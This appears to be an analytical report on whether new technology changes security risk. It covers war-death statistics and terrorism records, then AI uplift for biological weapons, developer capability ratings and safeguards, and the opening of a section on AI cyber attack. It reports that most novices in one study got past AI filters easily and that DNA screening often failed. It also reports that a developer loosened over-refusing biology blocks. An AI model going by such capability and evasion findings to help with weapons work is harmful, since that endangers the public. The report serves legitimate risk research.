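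Much of the technology worked. Precision weapons made up about 8% of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used against Iraq in 1991 and about two-thirds in 2003, when Baghdad fell in three weeks. Insurgents then hid among civilians and attacked with roadside bombs, which sensors designed to find tanks could not easily detect. In Afghanistan, the Taliban outlasted the world's most advanced army and returned to power in 2021.

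The forecasters paid too little attention to how enemies would respond and tended to assume that the United States would keep the technology largely to itself. In Ukraine, both sides have watched the battlefield with cheap drones, and the result has been closer to the stalemate Bloch predicted than to the quick victory Owens predicted.

### A short list drawn up by survivors

The proportion of technologies that changed security risk in kind depends on who draws up the list, so one case among these five does not establish a one-in-five chance for the next. Adding gunpowder might raise the proportion, while adding poison gas, which many people in the 1930s expected to destroy cities, would lower it. Historians also remember striking forecasts better than dull ones. Bloch is on the list because he foresaw the trenches, while hundreds of writers who wrongly predicted the next war are left out.

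These cases are useful mainly for showing how forecasts fail. With dynamite, a physical limit kept the harm small. Bloch, the forecasters of bomber warfare and the enthusiasts of the 1990s were all partly right about the technology but misjudged how governments, civilians or enemies would respond. A new tool's effect on security is therefore hard to predict from a demonstration that it works, and an early disappointment does not justify dismissing it.

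The absence of nuclear war so far is only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026 would have been about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

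The absence of nuclear war so far may be weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Anyone who examines the historical record will find no nuclear war that killed everyone, however high the risk of one was. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount the record for this reason. The problem is less severe for wars that would have left many survivors, because people would have been alive to observe that one had happened.

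Scott Sagan, in Mahnken's roundtable, recommends studying crises, false alarms and close calls, along with what might have happened if they had gone differently. These events leave witnesses and have been more common than nuclear wars. But they are hard to interpret, since the Cuban missile crisis can be read as evidence either that frightened leaders step back or that they were lucky. If each of three such crises had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the world would still have had a 73% chance of avoiding nuclear war in all three.

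## What two centuries of war data can show

No nuclear war between great powers has happened, but historians have recorded hundreds of other wars. If technology had changed the process that produces wars, the record should show a change in how often wars start or in the mix of small and large wars.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, concluded that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes, like those of blackouts, follow a power law. His model is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. Most later studies test whether it fits the years after 1945 as well as the years before.

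Changes are much harder to detect in war deaths than in road deaths, because one war can kill more people than all the others in a century combined. If about 1,000 people die on a country's roads each year, chance typically moves the total by about 30 either way, so a rise to 1,200 would be obvious within a year.

### A power law for wars

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, describe 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, using a list from the Correlates of War project. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16,634,907. (Battle deaths leave out most civilians.) Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the frequency of wars of size x is proportional to x^−1.53. The chance that a war past that mark reaches size x or more is therefore:

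(x ÷ 7,061)^−0.53

The exponent drops from 1.53 to 0.53 because this formula adds up the probabilities of all sizes from x upwards. The Second World War was about 2,356 times the size of the smallest war in this group, and 2,356^−0.53 is about 0.016, or 1.6%. The group contains 51 of the 95 wars, so the formula predicts about 0.8 wars at least as large as the Second World War, and there was one. The 1.6% is a rough estimate, since moving the exponent by its margin of error, 0.07, gives anything from about 0.9% to 2.8%.

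*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* concludes from this pattern that there is no fundamental statistical difference between catastrophic wars and smaller, more common ones. A single enormous war is therefore not evidence that a new process has begun.

Clauset and colleagues also studied how wars escalate, using yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008. In civil wars, annual deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold the next year as to fall tenfold. The largest civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. A new technology that made wars escalate more could therefore make catastrophic wars more likely, even if the number of wars stayed the same.

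### Why the average never settles

Under this power law, a war ten times as large is about 30% as common, so each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before. The total grows without limit as larger wars are included, so the formula has no finite average. In the record of 95 wars, the Second World War alone contributes about 175,000 deaths to the average, and that contribution is 22 times the median death toll.

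Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates the pattern by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that Americans were shrinking, until they measured a giant.

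Long periods without a giant war are also unsurprising. Clauset's model produces a war at least as large as the Second World War about once every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2026 is about 60%, so the absence of such a war, like the absence of nuclear war, is only weak evidence of a low risk. The statistician Pasquale Cirillo goes slightly too far when he writes in *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

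### Two studies that found no change

Clauset tested the "long peace", the scarcity of large wars since 1945, in an analysis first published in 2018. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping each war's start date but drawing its size at random from the historical record.

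About 62% of the simulated histories contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars, so he could not reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed. The quiet period could fall anywhere in the 181 years. For one 64-year period chosen in advance, a simple calculation using the long-run rate gives a probability of about 15%, which is stronger evidence against the hypothesis but still not enough to reject it by the usual 5% standard.

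The contrast between the two periods also depends heavily on the world wars. Ten of the 19 earlier wars began between 1914 and 1939. The other nine began in the 91 years before 1914, or about one every ten years, which is not very different from the rate after 1940.

Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, the date would arrive only a few decades sooner. He told Nautilus that the wait might be shorter with a richer model that included who was fighting, where and why. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller gave a similar figure, 150 years, in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*

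Clauset calls the apparent stability a mystery, since population, trade, medicine and the technology of war have all changed enormously since 1823. He suggests that regional changes may have cancelled out, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, or that the data may be too sparse to show a real change. He concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic, but this applies to large, rare wars that have still happened often enough to count. It is much less informative about wars that might kill hundreds of millions.

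Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, looked much further back, at 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. The death tolls again appeared to have an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted a distribution to the stretched data, and converted the result back. For conflicts above their main threshold, the estimated true average was about twice the average in the record. The historical average therefore understates the danger of war, because the worst possible wars have not happened yet.

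The average gap between conflicts with at least five million deaths was 93 years, and the gaps varied so much that 70 years without one was not unusual. Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend since 1500 in how often large conflicts began. Their estimates changed little when they removed observations at random or used different death tolls. This matters because estimates of the death toll from the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million.

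Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, object that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their data, so nobody could check the work. They also argue that a test of the whole series can miss a recent change. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 500 times, then switches to a coin with a 30% chance of heads for 65 more flips. The expected total is about 270 heads out of 565, which is consistent with a fair coin. The last 65 flips would look very suspicious on their own, with about 20 heads where a fair coin would give 32 or 33.

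### Studies that found a change

Spagat and van Weezel therefore compared the periods before and after a possible break. They took 574 wars between 1816 and 2007, including civil wars, from a list by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch. For each war, they calculated battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world. The rate was 781 for the Second World War, 499 for the First World War and 52 for the American Civil War.

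Their test is simple. Three of the 362 wars up to 1945 killed at least 52 people per 100,000. If nothing changed, each of the 212 later wars had a 3 in 362 chance of being that deadly. The chance that none of them would be is:

(1 − 3/362)^212 ≈ 17%

None was, but a 17% chance is too high to rule out luck. Spagat and van Weezel repeated the test for many other sizes and never reached the 5% standard with a break in 1945. When they moved the break to 1950, many of the results met that standard, and some met a 1% standard. This is mainly because the Korean War and the later phase of the Chinese Civil War both began between the two dates, so moving the break put both in the violent period. The result is suggestive, but it deserves some caution because it depends on moving the break by five years.

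In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) used data on 95 wars between states to estimate the date of any change in how deadly wars were, instead of choosing a date in advance. They modelled wars of all sizes, not only the largest, which gave them more information. The most likely date for a change was 1950, after which wars tended to be less deadly. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break might also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between the two periods was clear.

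The broadest search is by Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*. A change-point method splits a series into segments and scores how well a separate distribution fits each one. Extra splits always improve the fit, so the method charges a penalty for each and looks for the best total score:

Total score = misfit within the segments + penalty for the number of splits

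The method finds changes everywhere if the penalty is low and none if it is high. Power laws make the penalty harder to choose because one huge war can look like a new era. Fagan and colleagues first tried many methods on artificial data. When the data contained no change, one of their two preferred settings still reported three or more changes in about 64% of trials, and the other reported at least one in about 45%. They therefore trusted a date most when both settings agreed on it.

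In the Correlates of War data, which here included civil and colonial wars, the researchers found changes around 1913, just before the First World War, and around 1946, just after the Second. They also found possible changes in the 1830s or 1840s and strong signs of one around 1994, shortly after the Cold War, but these results depended more on the data set and on whether the researchers adjusted for population. They found no change in wars between non-state groups.

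The two best-supported dates fall on either side of the world wars. They show that the early twentieth century was exceptionally violent, but not that the world was more peaceful after 1946 than before 1913. *Pi-Change* (2026) presents a newer method that also finds breaks at the two world wars, but this adds little independent support because the researchers gave the method 1914 and 1939 in advance as likely dates.

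### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement is about whether to adjust war deaths for population. The adjustment makes recent wars look smaller. A war would now have to kill about 64 million people in battle to match the Second World War's rate of 781 per 100,000. Spagat and van Weezel say they get nothing like their results without this adjustment, which they defend as the right way to measure an average person's chance of dying in war. Clauset objects that the adjustment implies we should expect more deaths in a war in Yemen if Canada's population is larger. Both measures are useful, but the unadjusted one is more relevant to whether the process that generates wars has changed.

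The choice of wars matters just as much. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel criticise the list of interstate wars that Clauset used. For the years before 1920, that list includes a war only if Britain or France recognised the participants as states. As a result, it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and China appears peaceful until 1884.

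Spagat and colleagues switched to Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, regardless of who fought them. In the older list, wars started half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950, but in Project Mars they started nearly twice as often in the nineteenth century. At the pre-1951 rate, about 82 wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011. Only 49 did, and the probability of so few at that rate is below one in 10,000.

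This is strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent, but weaker evidence that the largest ones did. The list contains three wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed in action before 1900, seven from 1900 to 1950, and four from 1951 to 2011. Such wars were more common per decade after 1950 than in the nineteenth century. Medicine also complicates the comparison. Modern armies save many wounded soldiers who would once have died, so battle deaths can fall even if the fighting is just as fierce.

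The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Wars probably became less frequent after about 1950, and the average person's risk of dying in one probably fell. Nobody has shown that the chance of another war on the scale of the Second World War has changed. These results also don't show whether nuclear deterrence caused the post-war peace.

### The latest figures

Most of these data sets end before 2012, and the years since have been more violent. *UCDP* (2026), the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's annual update, counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts passed 1,000 battle deaths that year, the most since 1992.

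OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reports about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in the latest year it covers, up from 187,000 the year before. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, about 62% of all battle deaths. Deaths from one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians, rose more than fivefold to about 76,500. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) uses the same programme's data but gives a total of more than 255,000, so even current figures are uncertain by several per cent.

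These numbers make it harder to argue that the world is steadily becoming more peaceful, but they are weaker evidence of a new threat regime. The programme counts many conflicts that are far too small to appear in the studies of large wars, and the number of states that could fight has grown since 1946. Rustad attributes the high death toll mainly to Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, where the fighting is over territory and political control. New technology, especially drones, has changed how some of these wars are fought, but the figures don't show that it caused them.

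### Mass killing by non-state groups

The claim that small groups are becoming more dangerous needs a different record, since studies of wars between states leave such groups out. These are some of the deadliest attacks of the past century, with approximate tolls:

| Year | Attack | Deaths | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Communist bombing of a church in Sofia | At least 150 | Explosives |
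| 1978 | Arson at a cinema in Abadan, Iran | About 400 | Fire |
| 1985 | Bombing of Air India Flight 182 | 329 | Explosives |
| 2001 | Al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States | Nearly 3,000 | Hijacked aircraft |
| 2014 | Islamic State's massacre of Iraqi cadets near Tikrit | More than 1,000 | Guns |
| 2017 | Lorry bombing in Mogadishu | Nearly 600 | Explosives |
| 2023 | Hamas-led attack on Israel | About 1,200 | Mainly guns |

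The worst terrorist attacks have become deadlier since the 1920s, but none has exceeded the toll of September 11, 2001 in the 25 years since. None of the attacks in the table needed a recently invented weapon, and attacks with more exotic weapons have killed far fewer people. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas killed fewer than 20 people in Tokyo in 1995, and anthrax letters killed five in the United States in 2001.

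Rising records would be weak evidence that the underlying risk had changed, because an unchanging process also produces them. In a series of 100 attacks, the first is a record by default, the second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on, which gives about five records on average. If the attacks' sizes follow a power law, each new record may be several times as large as the last. Clauset and the physicist Ryan Woodard estimated in 2013 that the chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 occurring since 1968 had been between 11% and 35%. Such an attack was unlikely, but it could plausibly have happened without a change in the nature of terrorism.

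Armed groups that control territory can kill many more people than secret cells. In 2025, a paramilitary alliance captured El Fasher, in Sudan, and massacres followed. Uppsala University names them as the main reason for that year's surge in one-sided violence. The worldwide toll from such violence rose by more than 60,000, so the massacres probably killed tens of thousands. The perpetrator was a non-state actor, but it had an army, a captured city and time, so the massacres don't support the prediction that a few people will soon be able to kill on this scale.

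### How large a change could go unseen

Suppose that wars as large as the Second World War used to occur once every 161 years on average, a yearly risk of about 0.6%, and that a new technology suddenly multiplied that risk by ten. The chance of at least one such war in the next decade would rise from 6% to 46%. There would still be a 54% chance of no such war in that decade, in which case anyone who studied the dates of past wars would see nothing unusual.

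Even another world war would not settle the matter statistically. Because the old rate already gives a 6% chance of one within a decade, a single war would narrowly fail the usual 5% standard. It would take two. The table gives the chance that a test based only on the number of such wars would detect a real increase:

| Years of data after the change | Risk doubles | Risk rises fivefold | Risk rises tenfold |
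|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| 25 | 4% | 18% | 46% |
| 50 | 13% | 46% | 82% |

After ten years, the test would miss a tenfold increase in risk about 87% of the time. Ten years without such a war would rule out only increases of more than about 48-fold. A fall in risk is even harder to confirm. If wars of this size had become impossible in 1945, their absence would not be statistically significant at the 5% level until about 2427.

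Researchers can learn much more, and sooner, from failed plots, minor attacks and accidents than from catastrophes, because these happen more often, provided that the same causes drive both. Spagat and colleagues calculated that they had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall after 1950 in the frequency of wars of about median size or larger. For an event that normally happens once a year, ten years of data would give about an 84% chance of detecting a doubling in frequency.

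That condition may not hold for the dangers that worry Bostrom and Joy. A government might see no increase in small biological attacks before the first one that killed millions. And if five people released an engineered virus, a list of battle deaths in wars between states would leave out their victims, no matter how many died.

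## Whether AI has lowered the barrier to biological weapons

Experiments can partly test whether more people have become able to make a biological weapon, which war records can't show. Since 2025, researchers have compared how beginners with AI models and beginners with only the internet perform on biological tasks. They call the extra ability that AI provides uplift. So far they have found a lot of it in tests at a computer and little in the laboratory.

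### Skill, teamwork and secrecy

Long before chatbots, specialists in past weapons programmes argued that information was not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It concludes that such programmes were slow and expensive, and that even heavy spending rarely achieved what was expected. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a written procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another until an experienced person shows the newcomer what to change. People acquire much of this tacit knowledge by working together in person.

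Organisation matters too. Specialists have to share results, admit mistakes and learn from each other, which is harder in a secret programme, where they cannot ask former colleagues for advice. In an earlier article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that such intangible factors held back the smaller programmes of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo as well as larger ones.

The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme, which Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive non-state one yet discovered. The cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and engineers, according to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*. Its members sprayed what they had made around Tokyo several times in the early 1990s, with no confirmed deaths. Repeated failure did not discourage them, Bleek concludes, though they did far more harm with nerve gas.

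Bleek counts only one other known non-state attempt of this kind, the American anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced researcher at an army laboratory. Aum was rich but lacked the right experience and failed, while an expert who apparently worked alone managed to kill. Both cases support the argument about skill, but the letters are evidence against the idea that an attacker also needs an organisation. Two cases are too few to justify much confidence, and a well-informed adviser might have caught some of Aum's mistakes.

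Researchers dispute whether AI could be that adviser. George Mason University (2024) summarised Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The two sides may partly be describing different tasks. A government that wants large quantities of a dependable weapon has a harder task than someone who needs a contagious agent to work once.

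### Beginners at a computer

The best-known measure of AI's practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts on such problems. Experts score only 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. Their scores are low partly because each question lists several statements, and a person must identify all the true ones and no others. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time gets the whole question right only about 24% of the time.

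Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, using AI on alternate tasks. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, worked on long problems or coding tasks, some with AI and some without.

Overall, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the beginners with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

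The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the beginners look better by comparison. The written results also depend on just ten people. On one long virology problem, AI made no clear difference, perhaps because the researchers had given everybody the most important scientific paper. If so, AI was mainly helping people find the right source. On many tests, AI did better alone than with a beginner. In molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and beginners with AI 25.3%.

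Planning an attack takes much more than answering questions. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked 527 people with limited training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in an exercise. The 139 people in the biological group had taken a relevant course but had not finished a degree. Of these, 49 used an unreleased AI model from the start, 45 used only a search engine, and 45 planned with a search engine and then revised their plans with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had influenced.

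The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The uplift met this standard for radiological plans but not for biological ones. This strict rule could miss a model that helped people start a plan but not improve one.

The more sceptical panel of experts gave biological plans made with AI an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. This figure is a guess, because nobody carried out the plans. If it were accurate, about one in every 40 beginners who tried would succeed, which would be alarming.

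### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 people did physical laboratory work. They were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and they worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

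Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, but the trial was a weak test because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The result is compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

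The AI group did better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

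Gains of that size could compound over a long project. If a project has five independent steps, beginners usually fail at each, and AI multiplies the chance of success at every step by 1.42, the chance of finishing would be almost six times as high. At 2.62 per step, it would be more than 120 times as high, and at 0.74 it would fall by nearly four-fifths. The range for a single task therefore leaves the effect on a whole project very uncertain. The estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, which gives no sign of compounding, but the trial's nine total successes were too few to rule it out.

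### Why a good score may not help at the bench

Experts write test questions in the right technical language and include the details that matter, while a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to AI never gave it a photograph, and those who used AI more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the work is easier to learn by watching.

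The AI was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in November 2026. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the physical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, roughly twice the rate the original count implied.

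Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial revealed a barrier purely of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, although the success rate would have to double many times over to completely change the overall conclusion.

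The trial also provides little evidence about people who are already partly trained. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that they may gain more than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It also cites research showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. That research does not show that a beginner would succeed, but it removes one explanation for the 2025 result.

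### How developers rate their own models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that AI can match or exceed experts on many relevant tests, but that its effect on real risk remains substantially uncertain. One study by Anthropic had found that AI helped substantially with harmless tasks that imitate acquiring a weapon, while earlier studies by others had found little or no help. Researchers have to rely on such substitutes because treaties and national security laws limit what they may test. When the report came out in February 2026, the results of an industry-funded laboratory study were still pending.

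Developers have to decide what protection a model needs without waiting for better evidence. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's worry that AI could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) is more specific. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

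| Developer and model | Rating | What the rating rests on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent (2025) | High capability | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Safety Level 3 | The company could not rule out that further tests would show dangerous ability |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Early warning of a critical capability | The company's own assessment |
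| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Can help with known weapons, falls short on new ones | Tests before release, with "some uncertainty" |
| Reflection: Beam (November 2026) | Limited | Comparison with existing open-weight models, and a small trial without laboratory work |

The important change is from "we cannot rule it out" in 2025 to Anthropic's positive judgement in 2026. But these are companies' assessments of their own products, and they use different standards. Anthropic also revised its threshold for new weapons in August 2026. Reflection's rating shows how much the choice of comparison matters. If a new open-weight model's risk counts as limited as long as it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any model receiving a high rating.

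The ratings describe what a model can do, but most users get a version with safeguards. Anthropic blocks high-risk biology in its general model, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use the less restricted one. These filters can also hinder science. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests, though it still barred work in fields such as virology. Filters were weak in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where about 90% of people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

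There is now some evidence of worrying use of AI as well as worrying ability. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with its models could support weapons development. The company described five cases. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required the company to act. The users were scientists, which fits the suggestion that trained people have more to gain from AI than beginners do. However, risky research does not necessarily mean that anyone was planning an attack, and a company may notice a specialist's questions more easily than a beginner's.

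### What defenders have

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA can check what a customer is buying and why. Members of the main industry group, who screen orders voluntarily, say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity, but an attacker can choose a supplier outside the group. Members can also miss harmful orders. In a test that the FBI approved and that researchers at MIT described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of a dangerous virus. The pieces were not a working virus, but the result shows that screening was far from a reliable barrier. In September 2026, Gounder still listed gaps in DNA screening among the main weaknesses.

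If an attack happens anyway, speed matters most. In 2020, the first volunteer received a trial Covid-19 vaccine about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genome, but Britain did not approve one for general use until almost eleven months after publication. By the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

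Even 100 days would be slow against a fast outbreak. If cases double every five days, they double 20 times in that period and grow about a million-fold. If good masks, cleaner air and fewer contacts lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, cases grow only 32-fold. With five-day doubling, detecting the outbreak ten days earlier would mean a quarter as many cases when the response begins. But many monitoring programmes look only for known pathogens.

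Masks and clean air also work before anyone has identified the pathogen. They are ordinary goods that a country can buy in advance, although few countries did before Covid-19. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require in a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends cleaner indoor air and drugs that work against many viruses at once, and notes that AI could speed up detection and drug development.

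### Biology and the five tests

AI has probably increased the number of people who could cause mass harm, mainly among those with some scientific training. The published trials do not show how large the increase is, or that an average person can now make a biological weapon.

AI has not clearly changed how much damage one release could do, because contagious diseases could already spread around the world. That would change if AI helped someone make a pathogen worse than anything in nature. Researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus, but that virus infects only bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had safeguards.

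AI has strengthened some restraints on biological weapons and weakened others. A company that runs a model can see what its users ask, which gives investigators a record they might not get from a library or another website. That protection disappears if people run an open-weight model on their own computers. Tracing a pathogen to its maker was difficult before AI and remains so.

Defenders have at least as much time as before to respond once an outbreak begins, but they might have less warning of an attack if AI let plotters work with fewer helpers and make fewer visible mistakes. A lowered barrier would be hard to raise again, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A new disease might also be permanent, since smallpox is the only human disease that humanity has eradicated.

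### What a hundredfold increase would look like

The claim about small groups depends most on whether AI has increased the number of capable people slightly or by orders of magnitude, because the expected number of attempts rises with that number. Suppose 10,000 people can now carry out a biological attack from start to finish, and another 10 million have some university training in biology. If AI enabled one in a thousand of the second group to succeed, the number of capable people would double, and at one in ten it would rise about a hundredfold.

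The 2025 trial could not have shown a change that large. Because 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, even a 100% success rate with AI would have been only a 15-fold increase. A better trial would use a harder task that almost nobody could complete with the internet alone. If none of 75 people succeeded without AI and half of another group succeeded with it, that would be good evidence of at least a twelvefold increase. To show a hundredfold increase this way, about 600 people would have to try without AI and all fail.

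Participants would also have to do what Hong and colleagues left out, which was to obtain their own materials, set up the laboratory and join all the steps together. They would use a harmless organism throughout. Researchers would need to test partly trained people separately from complete beginners. If people in either group regularly finished the whole project with AI and almost never without it, skill would no longer be the barrier that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described.

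## Whether AI has changed cyber attack in kind

If AI has fundamentally changed any field of security, the change should appear first in cyber attack. Attackers work entirely on computers, so they have nothing physical to build or ship. Many people already want to attack, and incidents are common enough that researchers don't have to wait decades for data.

### The doubts about cyberwar

Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war must be violent, be a means to an end, and have a political purpose. He found no cyber attack on record that met all three conditions. In his view, what people called cyberwar was sabotage, espionage or subversion, all far older than computers.

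*The Myth of Cyberwar* (Erik Gartzke, 2013) argues that victims can usually repair a network, so cutting off an enemy's electricity achieves little unless soldiers are ready to take advantage of the blackout. Cyber weapons are also poor threats, because a government that reveals which weakness it would exploit gives its enemy the chance to fix it. Gartzke expected cyber weapons to help strong states more than weak ones.

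Even with AI, a program can't occupy a town. But Gartzke's point about threats depends on secret weaknesses being scarce. If AI lets a government find new ones for a few hundred dollars each, it can use one as a demonstration and its next threat will still be credible. Both men were also writing about war, whereas a gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom only wants money. Cyber attack could therefore become a different kind of danger to hospitals and companies without becoming war.

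### A network with no planned way in

The best evidence of what AI can now do comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest test so far, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review the design. Earlier networks had a weak path for models to find, but this one had none that its builders knew of.

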